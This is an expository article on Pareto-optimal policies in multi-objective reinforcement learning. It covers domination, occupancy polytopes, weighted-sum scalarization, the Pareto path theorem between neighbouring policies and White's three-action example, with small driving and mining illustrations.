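# Pareto-optimal policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning and domination between policies

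## What does it mean for one policy to dominate another?

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for each action and looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects the largest total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action earns a list of numbers instead, one for each thing that people want from the agent. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes a reservoir whose operators want irrigation water, flood protection and hydropower from the same dam gates. Usually no policy has the highest total for every objective, so "optimal" needs another meaning. The most common one is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

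### The decision process and the return vector

The usual formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is moving, what surrounds it) and a set of actions (brake, accelerate, change lane). It also gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). A starting distribution μ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s is a vector. For the car, its first entry might be the distance covered in the last second and its second a penalty for every close call.

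A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Running a policy produces a stream of reward vectors, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the later ones: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The return vector of the policy is the expected discounted total:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the chance events along the way and any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. J(π) has one entry per objective, and Jᵢ(π) is the entry for objective i.

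### Domination

Policy π′ dominates policy π if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every i, and Jⱼ(π′) > Jⱼ(π) for at least one j.

Suppose three driving policies have the following return vectors, with higher numbers better on both counts.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 2 |
| Steady | 6 | 8 |
| Hesitant | 5 | 7 |

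Steady dominates Hesitant. Between Fast and Steady there is no domination in either direction, since each wins on one objective. If Π is the set of policies that the agent may use, a policy in Π is Pareto-optimal, or undominated, when no member of Π dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that these policies reach:

front(Π) = { J(π) : π ∈ Π, and no π′ ∈ Π dominates π }

If these three policies are the only ones allowed, the front consists of (9, 2) and (6, 8).

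Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but two different vectors can be such that neither dominates the other. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes the ordering as partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. Being unranked is not the same as being equally good. Fast is unranked against both Steady and Hesitant, so if "unranked" meant "equally good", Steady and Hesitant would have to be equally good too, but Steady is better. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) notes that any two different vectors on the front are incomparable, or unranked, because otherwise one would dominate the other and remove it from the front.

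Dominated policies are safe to discard because each one is dominated by some Pareto-optimal policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for decision processes. Suppose we start at a dominated policy and repeatedly move to a policy that dominates the current one. Each new policy dominates all the earlier ones, so none can repeat. If there are finitely many policies, the sequence must end, and it can only end at an undominated policy. With infinitely many policies, the argument also needs the set of achievable return vectors to be closed and bounded. Otherwise, the returns could keep improving towards a limit that no policy reaches.

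There is a weaker notion that is easy to confuse with the main one. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no rival is strictly better on all objectives at once:

there is no π′ ∈ Π with Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for every i.

Every Pareto-optimal policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, but so are some dominated policies. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a single choice among five actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). The fourth action dominates all the others, so it is the only Pareto-optimal one. The second is weakly Pareto-optimal because no action exceeds its 0.8 on the first objective, but choosing it over the fourth gives up 0.5 on the second objective for no gain on the first. Optimizing one objective alone can lead to such a choice. Any policy that maximizes a single objective is weakly Pareto-optimal, but if several policies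 tie for the maximum, an optimizer that ignores the other objectives may return a dominated one.

### Why "undominated" does not mean "good"

Fast is undominated, but it is a bad way to drive for nearly everyone. A policy that is the sole best on one objective is always undominated, however poor it is on the rest. A particular user may even prefer a dominated policy to an undominated one. For example, a user who adds speed and safety gives Hesitant 12 points and Fast 11. That user should choose Steady, which gets 14. Domination guarantees only that each dominated policy has some better alternative, which may not be the undominated policy it is being compared with.

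Sometimes the domination test removes no policies. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contains an example with N successive choices between two actions, Up and Down. Each of the 2ᴺ deterministic policies (those that never randomize) has a different return vector of the form (x, 2ᴺ − 1 − x), where x runs from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. For N = 3, there are eight policies, with returns from (0, 7) to (7, 0). For N = 20, there are 1,048,576. The two entries always have the same sum, so one objective can gain only what the other loses, and every policy is Pareto-optimal. To shrink the set, the paper adds a second principle, fairness between the objectives, under which a smaller gap between the entries is better when the sums are equal. Roijers and colleagues call this a strong assumption that applies less broadly than Pareto optimality. It is hard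 to disagree, since a driver has no obvious reason to want equal scores for speed and safety.

The case for using domination as a first filter is that it assumes little about the user. A utility function maps a return vector to a single number that measures how much the user likes it. Roijers and colleagues consider strictly increasing utility functions, meaning that more of one objective with no less of any other always raises the number. Under any such function, a dominated policy scores below the policy that dominates it, so it can never be the best choice and can be discarded without knowing the user's function. Because this assumption is so weak, many candidates usually remain. Hayes and colleagues therefore object to treating the Pareto front as the automatic answer to a multi-objective problem, because it is typically too large and computing it can waste effort on policies with very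 low utility to the actual user. People often know more about the user than that more is better, and Hayes and colleagues think this knowledge should shape the search from the start.

### Policies, return vectors and coverage sets

"Pareto front" has two meanings in the literature. Roijers et al., Hayes et al. and Qiu et al. define it as a set of policies. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines it as a set of return vectors, which is the sense used above. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) use the term for both in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

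The difference matters because many policies can share one return vector. Mifrani and Noll give the example of states that a policy never reaches, where its choice of action has no effect on its return. If a car never leaves the motorway, and there are ten off-motorway states with three possible actions each, its policy can assign actions to those states in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic ways, all with the same return vector. If that vector lies on the front, all 59,049 policies are undominated, but they contribute only one point to it.

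Nobody needs to keep that many copies. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function in some given class. In symbols, a set K of allowed policies covers a class U if

for every u ∈ U there is a π ∈ K with u(J(π)) ≥ u(J(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π.

Roijers and colleagues add that each member of K must be best for at least one function in the class, which keeps useless policies out. Coverage sets are not unique, since any of the 59,049 copies would serve equally well. They also depend on the class of functions. Suppose all users of the car score a policy by a weighted sum of speed and safety, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. Steady then scores 8 − 2w and Fast scores 2 + 7w, so Fast scores higher only when w exceeds 2/3. If no user puts that much weight on speed, Steady alone is a coverage set, even though Fast remains undominated.

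Covering all increasing utility functions requires a Pareto coverage set, which contains at least one policy for every return vector on the Pareto front. Roijers et al. and Hayes et al. use "undominated set" to mean the policies that are best for some utility function in the class under study. For a narrow class, such as weighted sums, this set can be smaller than the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

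### Policies that are almost undominated

Learning from finite data rarely lands exactly on the front, so theorems about learning need a tolerance. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, a paper on imitating several experts, define an ε-approximate Pareto front policy as one for which no other policy improves every objective by at least ε and at least one objective by strictly more than ε:

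there is no π′ ∈ Π with Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ≥ ε for every i, and Jⱼ(π′) − Jⱼ(π) > ε for at least one j.

(The formula printed in the paper omits the opening "there is no", which the paper's explanation in words includes.) When a randomized learning algorithm produces the policy, the definition uses the policy's return vector averaged over the algorithm's randomness. At ε = 0 the definition reduces to ordinary Pareto optimality. Hesitant, which trails Steady by exactly 1 on both objectives, satisfies the definition at ε = 1 but not at ε = 0.9. The size of ε means little without the scale of the returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so a shortfall of 1 is one percent of the range.

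This tolerance accepts some dominated policies, however small ε is. Of the five actions, the second, (0.8, 0.2), is worse than the fourth, (0.8, 0.7), by 0.5 in the second objective. But the two are equal in the first objective, so the fourth does not improve *every* objective by a positive ε, and the second passes for every ε above zero. In general, the policies that pass for all positive ε are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones. A guarantee that the error shrinks to zero with more data therefore does not, by itself, rule out converging to a dominated policy. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is roughly the smallest amount that one must add to every entry of a policy's return vector before no Pareto-optimal policy dominates it. The gap is zero exactly when the policy is weakly Pareto-optimal.

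An ε-approximate front, a definition Roijers and colleagues take from earlier work, is a set that contains, for every allowed policy, a policy at most ε worse on each objective. Steady alone forms such a set at ε = 3, because Fast is better by 3 on speed and worse on safety.

### The starting distribution and the allowed rivals

With one objective, the starting distribution hardly matters because some policy is best from every state, and therefore best for any mixture of starting states. This doesn't hold with several objectives. For example, suppose every trip begins either on a motorway or in a town, and the driver makes a single choice, fast or slow, that determines the trip's speed and safety totals.

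| Start | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Town | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

Suppose a driver goes slowly on the motorway and fast in town, and each policy is scored on speed and safety, in that order. If all trips start on the motorway, this policy earns (0, 1), and nothing dominates it because no alternative is as safe. If all trips start in town, it earns (1, 0), and again nothing dominates it. But if half the trips start in each place, it averages (0.5, 0.5) and is dominated by the opposite policy, fast on the motorway and slow in town, which averages (1, 1). The opposite policy does better on both objectives because driving fast gains more speed on the motorway than in town, while driving slowly gains more safety in town than on the motorway.

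One could instead compare policies from each starting state separately, so that π′ dominates only if it is at least as good on every objective from every state. Li and colleagues discuss this alternative as aggregate Pareto efficiency. Dominating a policy is harder under this definition, so more policies remain undominated, including that of the driver just described. Li and colleagues prefer to fix a starting distribution, arguing that real inputs, for example the text that users send to a language model, have one. They also state that the two notions converge as γ approaches 1. This presumably requires states that lead into one another, so that the starting state matters less as γ increases. In the driving case each trip ends after one choice, so the two notions differ whatever the discount factor.

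Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal also depends on Π, the set of allowed policies, although whether one given policy dominates another does not. Removing the fourth of the five actions, (0.8, 0.7), makes both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5) Pareto-optimal. Adding policies to Π can stop a policy from being Pareto-optimal, but it can never make a dominated policy Pareto-optimal, because the policy that dominates it is still in Π.

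### The three-action example

The smallest useful test case has one state and three actions, with rewards

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (c, c), where c lies between 0 and 1.

After each action the process returns to the same state. A constant policy repeats one action forever, so its return vector is that action's reward vector multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the three constant policies have return vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10c, 10c). Multiplying all the vectors by the same positive number doesn't change which policies dominate which, so the reward vectors can be compared directly.

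| Comparison | First objective | Second objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A better | B better | neither dominates |
| A and C | A better | C better | neither dominates |
| B and C | C better | B better | neither dominates |

If only the constant policies are allowed, all three are Pareto-optimal for every c strictly between 0 and 1. This holds even at c = 0.01, where C earns a hundredth of what A earns on the first objective and a hundredth of what B earns on the second. At c = 0, both A and B dominate C, and at c = 1, C dominates both. C can stop being Pareto-optimal if the agent may also choose between A and B at random. For example, tossing a fair coin between them averages (5, 5), which dominates C at c = 0.4.

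### Early history

The relation is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and Roijers and colleagues trace it to his work of 1896. Furukawa in 1980 and Douglas White in 1982 applied it to Markov decision processes, and the example above, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), goes back to White's paper. White also generalized the Bellman equations, the standard way to compute the best value of each state from the best values of its successors, by replacing each single best value with a set of undominated return vectors. *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) defined the maximal returns and the maximal policies as separate sets, and *Vector maxima for infinite-horizon stationary Markov decision processes* (1998) distinguished policies that are maximal from all states from those that are maximal from one. The survey by Roijers and colleagues later organized the scattered literature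 by what is known about the user's utility function and which policies are allowed.

The second question matters for White's own theorem. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, gives a process with two states, two actions and 64 policies of the kind White considered, which choose actions based only on the current state and time. A full search finds six undominated return vectors from one of the states, but White's equations yield thirteen, and none of the 64 policies reaches the extra ones. Mifrani shows that the equations do hold if policies may also remember earlier states. Such memory does not always help, though. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), which allows randomized policies, cites a 2006 theorem that policies using only the current state and time can reach every Pareto-optimal return vector.

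## Which achievable returns are undominated, and which policies reach them?

When an agent may randomize, even a small problem has infinitely many policies. If there are finitely many states and actions, the return vectors these policies can reach form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points, like a convex polygon in two dimensions. The undominated returns make up part of its surface, and each of them maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. The explanation starts with where a policy spends its time.

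### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time that π spends on each pair of state and action:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Weighting each reward vector by its share gives the return:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

So the return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and the dependence is linear.

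For example, suppose a car starts on a motorway and at each step either stays there or leaves for a town, where it remains for good. Let γ = 0.9. A policy that always stays has a share of 1 on the pair (motorway, stay). A policy that leaves at once has a share of 0.1 on (motorway, leave) and 0.9 in the town.

### Why the achievable returns form a polytope

The time spent in a state comes from two sources: trips that start there, and arrivals from the step before. Every occupancy measure therefore satisfies one balance equation for each state s, where μ is the starting distribution:

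Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all s′ and a′.

Conversely, any non-negative numbers d that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′), or in any way if the state's share is zero. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022), a paper on problems with partly hidden states, uses the same rule to recover a policy from shares. The rule works because, once the policy is fixed, the balance equations have only one solution for the time spent in each state. Both d and the policy's occupancy measure solve them, so the two are equal.

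Memory therefore makes no new returns achievable. A policy that depends on the past also has an occupancy measure that satisfies the equations, so some policy that depends only on the current state has the same measure and the same return. Li and colleagues rely on this when they restrict their search to policies of the second kind.

The occupancy measures also form a polytope, because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define them and no share can exceed 1. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) credits this result to Derman (1970).

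The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, but averaging the two policies' action probabilities generally doesn't produce it. The car that always stays on the motorway spends 100% of its discounted time there, and the car that leaves at once spends 10%, so the average is 55%. A car that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay spends only 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 18%, of its discounted time there. To reach 55%, it must either stay with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11 at each step, by the rule above, or toss one fair coin at the start and stick to the result.

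The corners of the occupancy polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. A corner is a point that is not a mixture of two other points of the polytope. Suppose a deterministic policy's measure were a mixture of two measures y and z. Shares cannot be negative, so y and z must be zero wherever the mixture is zero. They therefore never use an action that the deterministic policy avoids, so both equal its measure, and that measure is a corner. Conversely, every corner is the unique maximizer of some linear function of the shares. Such a function is the return for some single-number reward, and any such reward has an optimal deterministic policy. Because the maximizer is unique, the corner must be that policy's measure.

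The formula for J is linear, and a linear map turns a polytope into a polytope whose corners all come from corners of the original, as Li and colleagues prove. The achievable return vectors therefore form a polytope too, and a deterministic policy reaches each of its corners. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues credit this description of the return space to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Some deterministic policies may have returns that are not corners, since mapping many dimensions to a few can send a corner of the original polytope to the interior or an edge of the new one.

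### Undominated returns maximize a positively weighted sum

Write w·J for the weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ. If the agent may randomize, the following holds in every finite problem:

An achievable return J\* is undominated if and only if there are strictly positive weights w such that w·J\* ≥ w·J for every achievable return J.

The "if" part holds because a weighted sum with positive weights is a strictly increasing utility function, so any return that dominated J\* would have a larger sum.

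The "only if" part uses the flat sides. Let v₁, …, vₘ be the return vectors of the deterministic policies, so that every achievable return is an average Σ λₖvₖ with non-negative λₖ that sum to 1. Given an undominated J\*, look for the achievable return that beats it by the largest total margin:

maximize t₁ + … + tₙ, subject to Σ λₖvₖ = J\* + t, t ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and Σ λₖ = 1.

The maximum is 0, because a positive margin would mean that some return dominates J\*. This is a linear program, and the duality theorem of linear programming pairs it with a second program that has the same optimal value. The second program has a variable wᵢ for each objective and a variable z for the condition Σ λₖ = 1:

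minimize z − w·J\*, subject to wᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, and z ≥ w·vₖ for every k.

Its minimum is also 0, so some w and z satisfy z = w·J\*. Then w·J\* ≥ w·vₖ for every deterministic policy's return vₖ, and the same bound holds for every average of these returns. So J\* maximizes the weighted sum with weights w, each of which is at least 1. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to 1 and keeps them positive, and J\* still maximizes the weighted sum.

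Li and colleagues state this theorem for arbitrary sets of returns, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, if the achievable returns filled a disc of radius 1 about the origin, (1, 0) would be undominated, but only weights proportional to (1, 0) would select it. Their proof of the "only if" part assumes that an undominated point is at least as good as every other point on every objective, which is a much stronger property. The error does not affect their use of the theorem, because the returns of a finite decision process form a polytope.

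The theorem also identifies the undominated policies. For fixed weights w, w·J(π) is the ordinary return for the single reward w·r(s, a). So a policy is undominated exactly when, for some positive w, it uses only actions that are optimal for this single reward in every state it visits. If several actions tie, the policy may choose among them at random.

The returns that maximize a given weighted sum form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a larger flat piece. If the weights are positive, the whole face is undominated, so the Pareto front is a union of complete faces. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* points out the drawback that when a face contains more than one return, the weights do not determine which one the agent will get.

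With two objectives, the front is a chain of edges or a single point. With three, it can include an edge without including the whole of either flat side next to it. Suppose the directions pointing straight out of the two sides are (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1). Each has a negative entry, so neither side as a whole is on the front. But the directions add up to (1, 1, 2), whose entries are all positive. The returns that maximize the sum of objectives with these weights are exactly those on the edge, so the edge is undominated. Li and colleagues turn this into a general test: a face is on the front exactly when some non-negative combination of the outward directions of the sides meeting there is positive in every entry. They also found a case with only four states, three actions and three objectives in which an undominated corner touches no undominated side.

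### What a zero weight lets through

When an objective has zero weight, as when an agent optimizes only one objective, a dominated policy can tie for the highest score. In the three-action example with c = 1, the weights (1, 0) give A, C and every random mixture of the two a score of 1, although C dominates A. Any positive weight on the second objective breaks the tie. With weights (0.99, 0.01), for example, C scores 1 and A scores 0.99.

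Maximizing a weighted sum of returns can give an undominated return vector even if some weights are zero. If only one return vector maximizes the sum, that vector is undominated, because any vector that dominated it would score at least as much and so would also maximize the sum. If there are ties, maximizing a second sum with all weights positive among the tied policies gives an undominated return vector.

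### The polytope of the three-action example

With a single state, the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities (p_A, p_B, p_C) of the three actions. These lists form a triangle with one corner for each action. Without the common factor 1/(1 − γ), the return is (p_A + c·p_C, p_B + c·p_C). On a graph with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1), and C is at (c, c), on the diagonal between the axes.

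When c is below 1/2, C lies on the origin's side of the line from A to B. The achievable returns fill the triangle ABC, and the edge from A to B is the whole Pareto front. With equal weights, every point on this edge scores 1/2 and C scores c. Although C is a corner of the triangle, an even mixture of A and B dominates it. An undominated policy can mix A and B in any proportion but never plays C.

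For c above 1/2, C lies beyond the line from A to B, and the front bends outwards through C. Points on the edge from A to C maximize the weighted sum with weights (c, 1 − c), and points on the edge from C to B maximize it with weights (1 − c, c). At c = 0.6, C is the best action whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.4 and 0.6. The line from A to B is now the inner edge of the triangle, and C dominates its midpoint. A policy is undominated unless it plays both A and B, in which case moving equal amounts of probability from A and B to C increases the return on both objectives.

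When c = 1/2, C is the midpoint of the line segment from A to B, so the triangle collapses to that segment and every policy is undominated.

### How much do neighbouring policies differ?

Two undominated policies are neighbours if their returns are the endpoints of an edge of the return polytope and that edge lies on the front. Li and colleagues prove that, if the process can start in any state, neighbouring deterministic policies "almost surely" differ in the action at just one state. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when transition probabilities and rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range.

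Their proof compares an edge with the path traced by mixing two policies' action probabilities. If the policies differ in only one state, the returns of the mixtures lie on a straight line. If they differ in more than one, the path is almost always curved, so it cannot be an edge. In the car example, one policy stays on the motorway but would drive slowly if it were in town, while the other leaves the motorway at once and drives fast in town. A car that tosses a coin at every decision to choose between them spends about 41% of its discounted time driving slowly in town, which neither original policy does. The rewards for driving slowly in town can therefore move the mixture's return off the line between the two policies' returns.

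The result greatly reduces the number of policies to check when searching for neighbours, and algorithms that move along the front from one policy to the next use this. With ten states and three actions, only 20 of the 59,049 deterministic policies differ from a given one in a single state.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* gives another way to see the result. If every policy visits every state, the corners, edges and faces of the occupancy polytope fit together as they do in the set of all policies, where every edge joins two deterministic policies that differ in one state. An edge of the set of achievable returns can be an exception only when the map from occupancy measures to returns flattens a larger face into that edge.

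Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe two ways in which the one-state claim then fails. In the first, which they call aliasing, several policies share a corner. Suppose half of all trips start on a motorway and half in a town, and the town has two lanes with identical rewards. One policy drives fast on the motorway and takes the left lane in town, while its neighbour drives slowly on the motorway and takes the right lane. They differ in two states, but only the motorway choice affects the return. Choices in states that a policy never visits also cause aliasing. Mifrani and Noll, who study problems with a fixed number of steps, remove this kind of duplication by changing the transition probabilities slightly, so that each deterministic policy has its own corner of the occupancy polytope.

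The second is that a deterministic policy lands in the middle of an edge. Suppose again that half the trips start in each place, that each trip ends after one choice, and that the rewards for speed and safety are these:

| Start | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Town | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

Driving fast in both states averages (3, 0), and driving slowly in both averages (0, 3). The two policies that drive fast in only one state average (2, 1) and (1, 2), which lie on the line between those points. So the policies at the ends of this edge are neighbours even though they choose different actions in both states.

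Sheebaelhamd and colleagues summarize Li and colleagues' condition as the requirement that every policy has a distinct return. The example shows that this isn't quite enough, since its four deterministic policies have four different returns. The proof requires that exactly two deterministic policies maximize the weighted sum that defines the edge. The rule holds again if slow driving in town earns (0, 4.2), because driving fast only on the motorway then averages (1, 2.1) and becomes a corner. This splits the edge into two, and the action changes in only one place along each.

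"Almost surely" is less reassuring than it sounds, because people don't choose rewards at random. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note that both failures occur in typical reinforcement learning test problems, such as grids with a few whole-number rewards.

### The Pareto path theorem

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a weaker statement that has no such exceptions. If two neighbouring deterministic policies π_A and π_B differ in k states, there is a sequence of k + 1 deterministic, undominated policies that starts at π_A, ends at π_B and changes the action at one state in each step.

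The proof is short:

1. Since the policies are neighbours, there is a weight vector w for which the returns that maximize w·J are exactly the line segment from J(π_A) to J(π_B). Both policies are therefore optimal for the single reward w·r.
2. With a single reward, a deterministic policy is optimal if it takes an optimal action in every state. The actions of π_A and π_B are both optimal in each state, so any policy that copies one or the other, state by state, is optimal too.
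3. Start with π_A and switch to the action of π_B in one of the k states at a time. Every policy along the way is optimal for w·r, so its return is on the segment.
4. No return on the segment is dominated. A dominating return would score at least as high under w, so it would also lie on the segment. But neither end dominates the other, so moving along the segment always trades one objective against another.

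In the speed and safety table, the path from fast everywhere to slow everywhere passes through one of the policies in the middle of the edge. In the two-lane example, the first step, changing lanes, leaves the return the same, and the second step moves it to the other corner.

Step 2 assumes that both policies choose optimal actions even in states they never visit. An optimal policy need not do so, because a bad action in such a state does not affect its return. The order of the switches then matters, since an early switch could lead the agent into a state where π_A would act badly. The theorem still holds if the switches begin with the states that π_A never visits and end with those that only π_A visits. The first group of switches has no effect on the return. During the middle switches, the agent only meets states where its current action is optimal. By the last group, the agent no longer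 visits the states being switched.

The same argument shows that the whole front is connected. Li and colleagues show that every undominated corner has at least one undominated edge if there is more than one such corner, but this alone would allow a front in several separate pieces. Any two undominated deterministic policies are each optimal for some positive weights, and the weights can be changed gradually from one set to the other while staying positive. The optimal policy has to change only finitely many times along the way. At each change, the old and new policies are both optimal for the same weights, so a path of one-state changes joins them without leaving the front. Together, these paths connect any two undominated deterministic policies.

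None of this limits k. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues infer that undominated policies agree in many states, and their method for learning from several experts benefits when they do, but the theorem does not guarantee it. If the table had a hundred starting states with the same kind of trade-off, the "fast everywhere" and "slow everywhere" policies would still be neighbours, even though they would differ in all hundred.

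### Long-run averages

For a system that runs indefinitely, an engineer may care about the average cost per step instead of a discounted total. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, extend the geometry to this case. They assume that under every policy the process settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, so the starting state doesn't affect the average. The occupancy measure becomes the long-run fraction of time spent on each state-action pair, and the balance equations now require only that the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. The achievable cost vectors again form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners.

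Adjacent corners of the occupancy polytope differ in one state, and randomizing in that state alone reaches every point on the edge between them. Suppose the two policies visit the state with frequencies ν₁ and ν₂, and the target is a fraction b of the first policy's occupancy measure and 1 − b of the second's. The agent should then follow the first policy in that state with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

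For example, suppose a van at its depot chooses between a 2-step errand and a 10-step errand, so ν₁ = 1/2 and ν₂ = 1/10. To divide its time equally between them, it must choose the short errand five times out of six, since five short errands take as long as one long one.

With more than two objectives, an undominated return may lie inside a face larger than an edge. Luo and Pappas show that mixing at most K deterministic undominated policies is enough to reach any undominated return, where K is the number of objectives.

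They also bound the number of neighbours. If the objectives conflict, an undominated corner has between one and |S|(|A| − 1) undominated neighbours, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The upper bound holds if every policy keeps visiting every state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a van can wait at its depot forever or drive a loop through two junctions, each with three lanes. With three states and at most three actions in each, the bound is six. But waiting has nine neighbours, one for each route around the loop, and all nine are undominated if waiting and the six lanes each serve a different objective.

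Luo and Pappas also state, incorrectly, that the edge between two adjacent undominated corners of the occupancy polytope is always undominated. In the three-action example with c above 1/2, A and B are two such corners, but C dominates an even mixture of them. Two policies can therefore be adjacent in the occupancy polytope without being neighbours on the front.

Their application is a sensor that decides at each step whether to transmit its estimate of a moving system over an unreliable channel. The objectives are a small estimation error and few transmissions. Every corner of the front is a threshold policy, which transmits once a certain number of steps have passed since the last successful update. Policies with successive thresholds are neighbours because they differ in only one state. For example, thresholds of 4 and 5 steps differ only in what the sensor does after exactly 4 steps.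 Trying the next threshold up or down is therefore enough to find the next corner in that direction. In their simulation of a pendulum-like robot, with a channel that delivers 30% of messages, a single threshold is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying different penalties in that range would keep returning the same policy.

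## When does a weighted sum of the objectives miss undominated policies?

A weighted sum of the objectives can miss undominated policies when only deterministic policies are acceptable. There may be no deterministic policies with returns between those of two others, so a policy can be undominated without being the best for any weights. If the agent may randomize, mixtures of deterministic policies fill in the returns between them. Every undominated return then maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights, so trying all the weights finds them all.

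Roijers and colleagues give the example of a company that mines two minerals and has three possible sites. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has both, but less in total. An owner with customers for each mineral may want to dig at the third site, even if no pair of prices would make it the most profitable.

### White's example, worked through

In the three-action example, this happens at c = 1/3. White used this case in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), with all rewards three times as large. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the three constant policies score, per step:

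A: w  B: 1 − w  C: w/3 + (1 − w)/3 = 1/3

The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 1/2, so C never has the highest score. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, since each earns nothing on one objective.

C becomes dominated if the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, because this averages (1/2, 1/2) per step and C averages only (1/3, 1/3). The average is the same whether the agent tosses the coin at every step or only once at the start.

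The agent can also alternate between A and B without any randomness. If it starts with A, its return is

(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = (1/(1 − γ²), γ/(1 − γ²)).

Multiplying alternation's discounted return by 1 − γ, to compare it with C's (1/3, 1/3), gives (1/(1 + γ), γ/(1 + γ)). The first entry is always above 1/2. The second is above 1/3 when 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. At γ = 0.9, alternation's unscaled return is (5.26, 4.74) in every run.

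At γ = 0.4, alternating between A and B earns (0.71, 0.29) on the rescaled measure, which does not dominate C, but playing A once and then B forever earns (1 − γ, γ) = (0.6, 0.4), which dominates C. This works down to γ = 1/3. Below that, no deterministic policy dominates C, even with unlimited memory. If a policy plays A first, it can earn at most γ on the second objective, which is less than C's 1/3, and the same bound applies to the first objective if it plays B first. Starting with a few rounds of C doesn't help, because the rest of the policy would still have to dominate C. By the same argument, for any c below 1/2, C is undominated among all deterministic policies exactly when γ < c. So weighted sums can miss undominated policies even when the agent can vary its actions over time.

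If γ is at least 1/2, a fixed sequence of A and B can replace the coin in this example. Suppose the first objective should receive a share x of the discounted total. Its required share of the remaining discounted total is then (x − (1 − γ))/γ if the agent plays A now, and x/γ if it plays B. Because γ ≥ 1/2, at least one of these numbers lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can play the corresponding action and repeat the procedure at every step. At γ = 0.4, no sequence of A and B gives the first objective a share between 0.4 and 0.6.

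### Why rule out random policies?

Roijers and colleagues think that tossing a coin may be inappropriate when a policy decides a patient's treatment, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners. Switching between policies on a fixed schedule avoids the coin toss, but only if the decision recurs. A surgeon who operates once on each patient could alternate treatments from one patient to the next, but order of arrival would then decide who gets which treatment, which is hardly less arbitrary than a coin toss.

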